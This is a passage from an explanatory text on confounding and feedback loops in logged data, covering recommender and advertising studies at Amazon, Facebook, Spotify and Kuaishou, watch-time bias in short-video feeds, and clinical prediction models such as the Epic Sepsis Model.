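eBay's adverts influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the cost came from frequent customers, whose purchases the adverts did not influence. A model that targeted adverts by the probability of a purchase would therefore favour the frequent customers, on whom eBay was already wasting money. The result may not apply to a little-known company, because its customers could not find it as easily without an advert.

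### Recommendations on Amazon

Clicks on a shop's own recommendations raise the same problem. Estimates based on counting these clicks had credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of site activity and revenue. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) give the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. She might well have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation only saved her some effort. They call this a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click, which leads to a visit that would not have happened otherwise.

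The data came from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. Between September 2013 and May 2014, they made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products. Codes in Amazon's web addresses show whether a visitor arrived through a search or a recommendation, and about 30% of visits came from recommendations.

The researchers couldn't switch the recommendations off, so they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while interest in the products recommended beside them stayed the same. They split the clicks from one product to another into two parts:

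clicks = ρ(v − v′) + σv′.

Here v is the number of visits to the first product's page, and v′ is the number of those visits that might have led to the second product even without a recommendation. The rate of causal clicks is ρ and the rate of convenience clicks is σ. If v′ doesn't change during the jump, ρ equals the increase in clicks divided by the increase in visits.

For example, suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of them lead to a click on a second book. One day a television programme mentions the first book, and its page gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits brought 15 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. Applying that rate to the 100 visits on an ordinary day gives 3 causal clicks, and the other 9 are convenience clicks. Three is an upper limit, because the calculation treats every ordinary visitor as someone who would not have found the second book on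 their own.

The method fails if the programme also sends people looking for the second book. When the writer George Saunders appeared on *The Colbert Report* to promote *Tenth of December*, viewers may have become curious about his earlier books too. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked direct visits, those made by search or browsing, to each recommended product. They began with 4,774 jumps, each at least five times the product's usual traffic, and discarded a case if direct visits to any recommended product had varied by more than 30% of the size of the jump, which left about 4,300.

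In these cases, the estimated causal click-through rate (ρ) was about 3%, and at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without the recommendations. For ebooks and toys, more than 15% of visits to a product page led to a click on a recommendation, but the estimated causal rate was 5% or less.

The figure depends on how similar the visitors in a jump are to ordinary ones. People who come to look at one book from a television programme may be less inclined to browse. If so, ρ is too low and the share of causal clicks is larger than a quarter. The study also covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", and it counts page views because the toolbar could not identify purchases. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site with 600,000 users, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%,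 also well below the estimate from counting clicks.

### Checking statistical corrections against Facebook's trials

Experiments cost money and withhold adverts from possible customers, so a company might hope to avoid them by adjusting for everything it knows about its users. Facebook's trials can be used to test whether this works. In each trial, eligibility to see an advert is random, so comparing eligible users with the rest gives the true effect, apart from sampling noise. Researchers can then estimate the effect from the ordinary records alone, without the random control group, and compare the two results.

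Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) presented a first comparison of statistical methods with experimental results, based on 15 Facebook trials with between 2 million and 150 million users each. Facebook users log in with one account on all their devices, so the trials avoided the error of counting one person's phone and laptop as two people. The published study, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, found that the statistical methods often failed to reproduce the experimental results.

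*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), a follow-up with 663 trials, reached the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the earlier 15 were an unlucky sample. It tested two methods. Matching compares people who saw the advert with people who didn't but had a similar estimated chance of seeing it. Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both who sees the advert and who responds, then relates what the models failed to predict about each. Both methods had access to more than 5,000 features of each user.

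The next table gives the results as lift, the percentage by which an advert increases an outcome. If 100 people would have bought without the advert and 106 buy with it, the lift is 6%. Marketers arrange outcomes in a funnel, from early steps such as looking at a page to late ones such as a purchase.

| Stage of the funnel | Median lift in the randomised trials | Median error of the statistical estimates |
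|---|---|---|
| Upper | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Lower | 6% | 62 percentage points |

An error of 62 points could turn a true lift of 6% into an estimate of 68%. An advertiser who relied on such an estimate might pay many times what the advert was worth.

The 5,000 features describe users, and more of the same kind would probably not have helped. Facebook auctions each advertising space, and the outcome depends on things such as the bids and the platform's estimate of how the user will respond. Gordon and colleagues conclude that these methods may not work until platforms also log the features specific to each auction. In the terms used for the shop, the missing confounder is part of the logging policy.

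### A feature that engineers use and then drop

Recording the policy's inputs is not enough if the next model ignores one of them. Merkov and colleagues give the example of a team that chose recommendations using feature x₁, added x₂ for a day, and then trained a new model on that day's log, leaving x₂ out of the model's inputs. A small example shows how the log can reverse the ranking of two items.

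Suppose a site recommends either a toy or headphones to 1,000 parents and 1,000 other users who are identical in x₁. Feature x₂ records who is a parent. Parents click on the toy 10% of the time and on the headphones 9%. Other users click on the toy 1% of the time and on the headphones 4%. While the site uses x₂, it shows each user the better item for their group 90% of the time and the other item 10% of the time, which produces this log:

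| | Toy | Headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 90 clicks from 900 views | 9 clicks from 100 views |
| Other users | 1 click from 100 views | 36 clicks from 900 views |
| All users | 91 clicks from 1,000 views (9.1%) | 45 clicks from 1,000 views (4.5%) |

A model trained without x₂ can use only the bottom row, so it recommends the toy to everyone. The adjustment formula, which weights the two groups by their shares of all users, gives ½ × 10% + ½ × 1% = 5.5% for the toy and ½ × 9% + ½ × 4% = 6.5% for the headphones. If the site must show everyone the same product, it should show the headphones.

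Engineers can safely ignore x₂ if it had no influence on what the site showed to users with the same x₁. In that case

P(click | do(action), x₁) = P(click | action, x₁),

and the simple model estimates the right quantity even if x₂ has a strong influence on clicks. Leaving out a feature that the policy used yesterday requires the adjustment formula, and engineers dislike it because they then have to fit the larger model they were trying to avoid, along with a model of how x₂ is distributed.

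If each model trains only on the previous day's log, the damage lasts one day. The mistaken model shows the toy to both parents and other users 90% of the time, so its log contains the same mix of the two groups for each item. The click rates in that log are 5.5% for the toy and 6.5% for headphones, so the next model returns to headphones.

An A/B test with a shared log prevents this recovery. Suppose version A uses only x₁, version B uses both features, and each serves 2,000 users a day, half of them parents. Even if A starts by showing mostly headphones, the click rates in the combined log are 8.5% for the toy and 5.8% for headphones, so A switches to the toy. The next day, the combined rates are 6.8% for the toy and 4.8% for headphones, so A stays with the toy.

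The test would also overstate the value of x₂. Version B gets clicks from 6.8% of its users and version A from 5.6%, an apparent gain of 1.2 percentage points. If A were trained on its own log, it would reach 6.4%, and the gain would be only 0.4 points. A team could therefore keep an expensive feature mainly because its presence in the log had made the alternative worse.

Merkov and colleagues simulated a larger version of this, with five possible values each for x₁ and x₂, ten items for the site to choose from, and 400,000 samples. Spread evenly, that would be 1,600 samples for each of the 250 combinations of features and item, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why clicks fell after the team dropped x₂.

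### Click and sale models that confound each other

Large companies often give different parts of a decision to different teams. An advertising company that wants sales may have one model for the probability of a click and another for the probability of a sale after a click. It multiplies the two and shows the item with the highest product:

P(sale | item, x′, click) × P(click | item, x″).

The sale team trains its model on features x′, and the click team trains its model on x″. Both sets of features influence which item the user sees, but each set lacks some of the features in the other. Merkov and colleagues point out that each model is therefore confounded by the features that only the other uses.

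Suppose the click model includes the user's age and the sale model doesn't. Older users click more on cameras, so the system mostly shows cameras to them. Older users also buy a larger share of the items they click on. Clicks on cameras therefore lead to sales unusually often in the log, and the sale model attributes this to the cameras. As a result, the system will recommend cameras too strongly to younger users.

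The teams have a good reason for using different features. The sale model can train only on cases where someone clicked, so it has far less data, and a simpler model is less likely to fit noise in a small dataset. Following standard machine learning advice therefore leads the teams to use different feature sets, which creates the confounding. The same thing happens if one model determines whether to show a recommendation and another selects the item.

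Merkov and colleagues propose first fitting a single model with all the features. If the live system has to be simpler, engineers can then use the full model to find the simple rules that score best. This avoids the confounding but requires the teams to share a model, which the division of labour was meant to make unnecessary. Merkov and colleagues did not simulate these cases, so their argument rests on the causal diagram.

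### Is confounding avoidable if everything is on record?

Merkov and colleagues argue that a company can always avoid unobserved confounding in its recommender, because it can record every input to it. In advertising, rivals' bids also help decide who sees an advert, so they propose treating the company's own bid as the action, since it depends only on what the company knew. Alternatively, the company can compare users by what its system decided to show them, whether or not the advert appeared.

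The dropped feature and the separate sale model both fit this position, because the log held the necessary data and the mistake was in the training. Facebook's trials fit it less well. The auction software must have had its inputs when it ran, so someone could have stored them, but the researchers had 5,000 other features instead. A company could make the same mistake if it assumes its records are complete because software made the choices.

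The argument does not cover Amazon's convenience clicks. The recommender selected the hat to show, but the shopper decided whether to click on it, and the recommender's inputs do not record whether she was about to search for one. Complete records would help Amazon estimate the effect of showing the hat, but a count of clicks would still not measure that effect. The argument also does not cover eBay's spending, which depended on users' decisions to search and click.

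Adjustment also requires comparing similar customers who did and did not see the advert. A shop that shows the advert to every regular has no regulars who missed it, however complete its records are. Merkov and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation by building some random choice into their policies.

### Spotify's withheld recommendations

Spotify randomly withholds recommendations in a small share of eligible cases to measure their effect. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on these cases. The old model predicted only whether someone would play an item after seeing it recommended, so it favoured recommending an album to devoted fans, who check the artist's new releases every week and would find it anyway.

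The new model has a shared core and two outputs, p₁ for the probability of a play after a recommendation and p₀ for the probability of a play without one. Subtracting p₀ from p₁ can mislead because the two cover different periods. Spotify credits a recommendation with a play only if it follows within minutes or hours, but counts plays without a recommendation over two days, because people take longer to find music by themselves. If a fan had a p₁ of 30% and a p₀ of 40%, a reader who subtracted them would conclude that the recommendation made her less likely to play the music. The recommendations that Spotify's servers send and those that appear on users' screens also show a discrepancy of about 30%, so the two groups of cases are not quite alike.

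The researchers instead set two thresholds, so that Spotify shows the recommendation only if p₁ is high enough and p₀ is low enough. In a two-week test with millions of users, this rule reduced the number of recommendations shown by 7.1% compared with using p₁ alone. Time spent on recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. The rule may therefore have caused a small loss, but most of the withheld recommendations can't have added much to the time users spent on that content.

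The test doesn't support Vlontzos and colleagues' inference that about 93% of the recommendations were already causing plays that would not otherwise have happened. They had set the thresholds in advance to meet a target for the reduction, so the 7% partly reflects that target. A stricter limit on p₀ would have withheld more recommendations, and nobody knows how many more Spotify could have cut before listening fell. The Spotify figure doesn't conflict with Amazon's 75%, because the first is a share of recommendations shown and the second is a share of recommendations clicked.

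### Removing traces of the audience from the item

Other researchers try to make a recommender rely on causal features without using randomized data. In *CausalRec*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of shoppers who buy a phone, a case and a cable. Cases and cables often appear together in purchase histories, but only because people buy both for a new phone. A model that recommends cases to everyone who buys a cable will bother people who are just replacing a worn-out cable. CausalRec estimates which purchases lead to others and gives those links more weight.

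The model predicted users' next choices better than several rivals on four existing datasets. The paper gives the average gain in hit rate, the share of cases in which the chosen item was among those recommended, as 7.21% in one place and 4.71% in another. These results are weak evidence that the links are causal, because the test data came from the same kind of log as the training data. Cases and cables occur together in both, so a model scores better on the test by using the spurious link.

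Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, tested what happens when the spurious link changes. A ranker turns each item into a list of numbers, its representation, and learns these numbers from a log in which the old policy chose who got which item. If the policy showed some kind of track mainly to heavy listeners, the representation can absorb information about heavy listeners along with information about the music. The training method rewards a representation g(T) of item T according to

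J(g) = I(g(T); Y | Z) − λ · I(g(T); Z),

where Y is the outcome and Z stands for the user and the context. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information about the item that helps to predict the outcome for a given user. The second penalises information about who the user was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ranker still receives Z directly, so it can personalise.

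Felekis and colleagues prove that removing the non-causal part of an item raises J if that part carries information about the user but adds nothing to the prediction once the ranker has the causal part and Z. Too large a λ could also remove causal information, such as the language of a song's lyrics, which affects who enjoys the song but is also a good predictor of who heard it. Felekis and colleagues recommend raising λ from zero and stopping before predictions on the ordinary log get noticeably worse. They trained the model with gradient reversal, as in the web-store search experiment.

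For a controlled test, they took real users and videos from the public dataset KuaiRand, generated artificial clicks, and added a meaningless feature that was correlated with certain kinds of user. They then assigned this feature at random and left the rest of the test unchanged. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a clicked video above an unclicked one, averaged over 100 runs.

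| Training method | Feature linked to users, as in training | Feature assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7249 | 0.6914 |
| Weighting by the feature's true probabilities | 0.7079 | 0.7078 |
| Feature randomised during training | 0.7243 | 0.7243 |
| Penalty on information about the user | 0.7218 | 0.7212 |

The ordinary model lost accuracy when the link disappeared, which means it had relied on the shortcut. The penalty removed nearly all of this loss and lowered accuracy by 0.003 under the original conditions. The two middle methods require knowing which feature is spurious and how it was assigned, so they serve only as benchmarks. Weighting did worse than the penalty because a few examples received very large weights.

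Spotify tested the method for two weeks on millions of users of personalised playlists. The new ranker and the existing one had similar scores on logged data. In live use, the new one increased track plays by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%, all statistically significant. Because users were randomly assigned to a ranker, the improvement can be attributed to the new ranker, but not specifically to the removal of spurious features. A penalty of this kind might also help by reducing overfitting.

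The proof assumes that Z contains every relevant confounder, and Felekis and colleagues acknowledge that Spotify's data on users and sessions almost certainly doesn't. If a listener hears a song at a friend's house and then plays it when it appears in her playlist, the log doesn't show that she had already heard it there.

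## Short-video feeds: video length mistaken for interest

Search engines and shops can train on clicks, but users of a short-video feed such as TikTok or Kuaishou don't click to choose a video. Each video fills the screen and starts automatically, and the viewer swipes to move to the next one. Likes and comments are rare, but every view has a watch time, so companies train rankers to predict how many seconds a user will spend on each video and favour the videos with the highest predictions.

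Watch time depends on both the viewer's interest and the video's length. Suppose a viewer watches a 10-second cat clip to the end, then stops watching a 60-second recipe video after 20 seconds. The log records 10 seconds for the clip and 20 for the recipe, so a model that ranks by watch time puts the recipe first, even though she finished only the clip. Researchers call this duration bias.

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, found that watch time rose with video length across more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, a Chinese app that then had over 320 million daily users. Over 11 months, the feed also shifted towards longer videos, which they attributed to the company's goal of increasing watch time. Their chart can't rule out other causes, such as creators uploading longer videos, but a feedback loop would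 produce the same pattern.

### Kuaishou's correction by length group

Zhan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. The viewer and the video's content influence watch time, and so does length, since a longer video gives people more to watch. Length also influences which videos the feed shows, because a feed that maximises watch time favours long ones. That makes length a confounder. They want to keep its effect on watch time, which they regard as natural, and remove its effect on exposure. In principle, the adjustment formula from the shop example does this:

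E[W | do(U, V)] = Σ P(D = d) · E[W | U, V, D = d],

where W is watch time, U the viewer, V the video's content and D its length. The sum runs over all lengths.

The D2Q method sorts the logged views by video length and splits them into equal-sized groups. Within each group, it replaces every watch time with its quantile, the share of views in the group that lasted no longer. A single model learns to predict these quantiles for all groups. To rank a new video, the system converts the predicted quantile back into seconds, using the watch times in that video's group.

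Suppose 90% of views of 10-second videos last 10 seconds or less (the rest include a replay), and 75% of views of one-minute videos last 20 seconds or less. The cat clip then gets a quantile of 0.90 and the recipe gets 0.75. Because the feed ranks by seconds, D2Q converts these quantiles back to 10 seconds for the clip and 20 for the recipe, so the recipe ranks higher despite its lower quantile. D2Q predicts seconds more accurately, but it doesn't measure interest independently of length.

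Quantiles help because they put all videos on the same scale, from 0 to 1. When the target is in seconds, training usually penalises the square of each error, so a 30-second error on a long video counts 100 times as much as a 3-second error on a short one, and the model learns less from short videos.

D2Q follows the formula only loosely. The formula averages over every length, but a video has only one, and D2Q uses only the prediction for that video's own length group. This amounts to ordinary prediction that takes length into account. The plain regression that Zhan and colleagues use for comparison has the same inputs, so it could in principle learn the same thing.

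They compared the two models on 1.35 billion views from 47 million users. The table shows how often each model put a pair of views in the right order by watch time, across all users and within each user's own views.

| Method | Right order, all users | Right order, within users | Average error in watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 68.4% | 63.8% | 28.2 |
| D2Q, one group | 70.8% | 65.6% | 36.5 |
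| D2Q, 10 groups | 70.9% | 65.8% | 26.9 |
| D2Q, 30 groups | 71.5% | 66.6% | 26.5 |
| D2Q, 100 groups | 71.2% | 66.1% | 26.8 |

Most of D2Q's improvement in ranking came from predicting quantiles, even without grouping videos by length. With one group, it achieved about four fifths of its eventual ranking gain across all users and two thirds of its gain within users. Grouping mattered more for the error in predicted watch time. With too many groups, each group contained fewer views and the results got slightly worse.

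In a live test, Kuaishou used an extended version of D2Q with 30 groups in the feeds of 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. Over 24 hours, they spent 0.746% more time watching than users whose feed used plain regression. Chance would explain a difference of only about 0.15%, and the usual improvement from a new algorithm was around 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Kuaishou adopted the method. But showing longer videos can also increase watch time, and the reported measures do not include the lengths of the videos users saw.

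Results on public data are less favourable. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested D2Q on KuaiRand, a dataset from Kuaishou. With one common type of network, D2Q put 64.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 69.2% for plain regression. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used the same type of network on the same dataset and got 68.6% for D2Q and 68.7% for plain regression. D2Q had the smaller average error in both studies.

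These ranking scores all compare predictions with raw watch time, so a model can score well by favouring long videos. Zheng (2022) pointed out in *DVR* that common measures of recommendation quality have this duration bias, and proposed one that corrects for it.

### Comparisons with the same viewer and the same video

A length group mixes people who swipe on quickly with people who watch almost anything. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer Kuaishou system that compares each view with the same user's past views of videos of similar length. The score is the share of those past views that lasted no longer than the current one. Training rewards the top quarter of views, penalises views where the user pressed "dislike", and ignores the rest. The system does not convert the scores back into seconds, so a long video gets no credit just for being long. If the viewer usually leaves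 one-minute videos after five seconds, her 20 seconds on the recipe will score highly.

Factors other than length also distort watch time. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (2023) acknowledged that a video's popularity could do so, but ignored it for one of its main measures because length seemed to matter more. Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, TikTok's developer, try to correct for many such factors together. They compare each view with the user's own viewing history, divided into four groups by video length, and with everyone else's views of the same video. The second comparison removes the effects of length, topic and creator, since these are the same for everyone who watched that video.

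Comparing viewers of the same video also removes differences in quality between videos. Each video's scores average one half by construction, so an excellent recipe and a dull one get the same average. The comparison can show that a viewer liked a recipe more than other people did, but not which recipe is better. In live tests, ranking by this comparison alone increased watch time by 0.06%. Comparing users with their own history increased it by 0.25%, and combining the two increased it by 0.32%. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, so the smallest may be noise.

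Some errors in watch-time prediction have little to do with video length. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *DADF*, studied a Kuaishou model that overestimated watch time for short views and underestimated it for long ones. The pattern remained when they split the videos into four groups by length. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can predict exactly who will leave after two seconds. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) adds that skips, partial views, completions and replays are different kinds of behaviour, which a single predicted number can't represent well.

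Yang and colleagues kept the existing model and trained a second one to multiply the first model's predictions by a correction factor. In three live tests, average time spent per device rose by 0.65%, 0.24% and 0.20%. Kuaishou now uses the correction for all its traffic in the parts of the system tested. The corrected predictions are still in seconds, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that they measure interest independently of length.

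### Is it a mistake to use length?

Length does increase watch time, so a company that only wants to maximise minutes watched is partly right to use it. But the log can exaggerate how much length matters.

Suppose half of an app's users are patient and half are hurried. Patient users watch 30 seconds of a one-minute video and 8 seconds of a ten-second one. Hurried users watch 10 seconds and 6 seconds. The feed has learned that long videos gain the most from patient users, who account for 90% of the views of long videos, while hurried users account for 90% of the views of short ones. The average watch times, in seconds, are then:

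| | One-minute videos | Ten-second videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 28 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| If chance decided who saw what | 20 | 7 | 13 |

Showing a longer video adds 13 seconds of watch time on average. The difference in the log is 21.8 seconds, but the other 8.8 are spurious because they come from how the feed chooses who sees longer videos. The error matters even to a company that cares only about watch time, since switching hurried users to long videos would gain it 4 seconds per view instead of 21.8. A model that accounts for users' patience can avoid the error, just as the shop could by accounting for keenness.

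The feed's preference for long videos can also bias the log the other way, making short videos look better than they would with an ordinary audience. If the feed ranks by predicted seconds watched, it shows a short video only to people it suits very well, but a long one also to people it suits less well.

Showing videos at random removes both distortions. To create *KuaiRand* (2022), researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into Kuaishou's normal feed for two weeks. If long videos still get more watch time when shown at random, the way the feed selects videos can't be the reason.

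The remaining 13 seconds are useful to a company that wants more viewing time, but watch time is the wrong target for a company that wants to know what its users like, even when the data comes from random traffic.

Even a company that wants to increase total watch time should be careful about maximising watch time per video. A viewer with one minute to spare can watch six 10-second cat clips to the end or abandon three recipe videos after 20 seconds each. Total watch time is 60 seconds either way, but the recipes get twice as much per video. The company would do better to find out which videos make viewers stay longer or come back.

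Kuaishou's live tests of OneRec-V2 suggest that watch time and time in the app can rank systems differently. One version, trained only on users' responses to the older recommender's choices, raised watch time by 1.05% and time in the app by 0.17%, but users viewed 0.90% fewer videos and wrote 5.0% fewer comments. A second version, trained on both those responses and responses to OneRec's own recommendations, raised watch time by only 0.65% but time in the app by 0.23%, and both views and comments increased. The differences in time in the app are small, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives no confidence intervals for them, but the two versions ranked the same way on both measures in Kuaishou's Lite app.

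### What completion rate rewards

The obvious replacement for watch time is completion, either the fraction of a video that someone watched or the share of views that reach the end. *FlexRec* (2026) still uses watch time divided by length as its measure of interest on short-video data. Completion scores the cat clip at 100% and the recipe at 33%, which seems sensible, but it also favours short videos regardless of interest. A viewer who watches up to 20 seconds of every video, whatever it contains, will finish all those of 20 seconds or less but only a third of each one-minute video. A feed trained on completion would therefore favour short videos because of their length, just as the feed trained on watch time favoured long ones.

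*Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (2023) finds that completion is a much fairer measure when the videos are of similar length. One comparison by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. A model trained on completion was better than plain regression at ranking the viewers of a single video by watch time (67.5% of pairs ordered correctly, against 63.9%), but worse at ranking the videos that a single user watched (66.1% against 69.1%). The second result is weaker evidence because raw watch time favours long videos.

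Finishing a short video is also weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one. Zhao and colleagues looked at completed views on Kuaishou and WeChat and found that viewers liked or forwarded the longer videos more often. Their explanation is that a video's length cuts off the time that people would have been willing to spend on it:

observed watch time = min(time the viewer wanted to watch, video length).

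In the example, the viewer wanted 20 seconds of the recipe. She wanted at least 10 seconds of the cat clip, but she might have stopped at 11 or gone on for 50. If this is right, we can't tell from these two records alone which video she preferred. D2Q has the same problem, because everyone who watches a 10-second clip exactly once gets the same high quantile, however much they enjoyed it.

Zhao and colleagues train a model to predict how long a viewer wanted to watch. When the viewer leaves a video unfinished, the prediction should match the recorded watch time. When the viewer finishes it, training mainly penalises predictions below the video's length. In a one-week live test, the model increased mean watch time by 2.9% compared with the platform's existing system.

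The offline evidence that the model measures interest is less convincing. No dataset records interest directly, so Zhao and colleagues counted a viewer as interested if she watched past the 70th percentile of watch time or finished a video shorter than that. Finishing a five-second clip therefore counts as much as watching a long video past the threshold, although according to the theory, finishing a short clip is weak evidence of interest. The model also assumes that the time people want to watch is unrelated to the video's length, but someone may watch a dull minute of a recipe video just to see the finished dish. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) adds that the model ignores replays.

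A platform can also ask its users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a feed that shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on only about 0.5% of views, because it interrupts viewing. Unlike watch time, the answers aren't capped by the video's length. But users choose whether to respond, like the LaunchCast listeners who chose which songs to rate. If bored viewers swipe away without answering, the feed will look more satisfying than it is.

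## Hospital records: models that read the clinician's suspicion

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and vital signs, but it is also a log of clinicians' behaviour. A blood test appears in the record only if someone ordered it, often because something about the patient worried them. A model trained on these records can therefore detect an illness from the doctor's response to it.

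Even the amount of data in a record is a clue to how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones, and medication orders on almost seven times as many.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to test how well laboratory orders predict survival three years later. For 233 of 272 common tests (86%), the mere presence of an order was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive, often because doctors order the test at routine check-ups, as with cholesterol.

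The timing of a test order could matter more than the test result. The table shows survival among patients who had a white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection and other illnesses.

| Result | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
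| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely test someone's blood at 4 am, or twice in a day, unless they think the person is ill. Agniel and colleagues compared models that used a test's result to predict survival with models that used its timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test). For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these tests (68%). Using both was often best. The models were deliberately simple, and the levels of some substances in the blood vary over the day, so part of the effect of the hour may be biological.

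Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat this information as noise, because it captures a doctor's judgement that may appear nowhere else in the record. An insurer could reasonably use it to forecast costs, but it is less useful in a tool meant to alert the doctor, who already knows what she suspects.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

Clinicians' actions can also mislead a model when they are not among its inputs, because treatment changes the outcome. The best-known example, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the readable rules a program learned from the records was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

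Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because doctors knew the disease was dangerous for them and usually admitted them to hospital, often straight into intensive care.

Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if treated on an ordinary ward, but only 5% die if treated in intensive care. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 10% die on an ordinary ward. If the hospital sends every patient with asthma to intensive care and the rest to an ordinary ward, the recorded death rates are 5% with asthma and 10% without. A model that learns these rates predicts deaths correctly as long as doctors keep treating patients the same way. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients with asthma, who most need care.

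The project's most accurate models were neural networks. They had learned from the same records, but nobody could read them like a list of rules. The team decided not to use them on patients. It could have corrected for asthma, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from some pairs of features:

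log(p / (1 − p)) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the probability of death, β is a constant and each xᵢ is a feature such as age or asthma. Every f can be drawn as a graph, so a doctor can see whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, and so did those for some other serious conditions, such as chronic lung disease.

A doctor can then edit the graph for asthma. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the model could pick up the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing. Editing the graph removes a misleading number but doesn't supply the right one, since the records contain few patients with asthma who went without extra care. Someone also has to notice that a graph is wrong. Doctors know that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia, but they might mistake a less familiar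 error for a discovery.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Early treatment improves the chances of survival, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

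The Epic Sepsis Model converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications such as antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Antibiotics are a spurious feature because they don't cause sepsis, and the model can't use them as a signal until a doctor has prescribed them.

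The first large independent test took place at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). They measured discrimination, or how well the model separated patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. The usual measure is the AUROC:

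AUROC = P(score with sepsis > score without) + ½ · P(equal scores),

for one randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Epic's model got 0.63, whereas the company's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare.

At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Alerts could have been most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of them (7% of all sepsis cases).

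### Counting only predictions made before treatment

The 2021 test counted every prediction made until a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. By then, doctors have often started treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. A blood culture looks for bacteria, and high lactate can be a sign that organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

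The study covered 77,582 stays at Michigan, with sepsis in 4.9% of them. It applied three cut-offs to the same model's predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases that triggered an alert | Alerts followed by sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Up to the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Up to the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, about 5% of the model's alerts were correct, roughly the same as if the hospital had picked patients at random.

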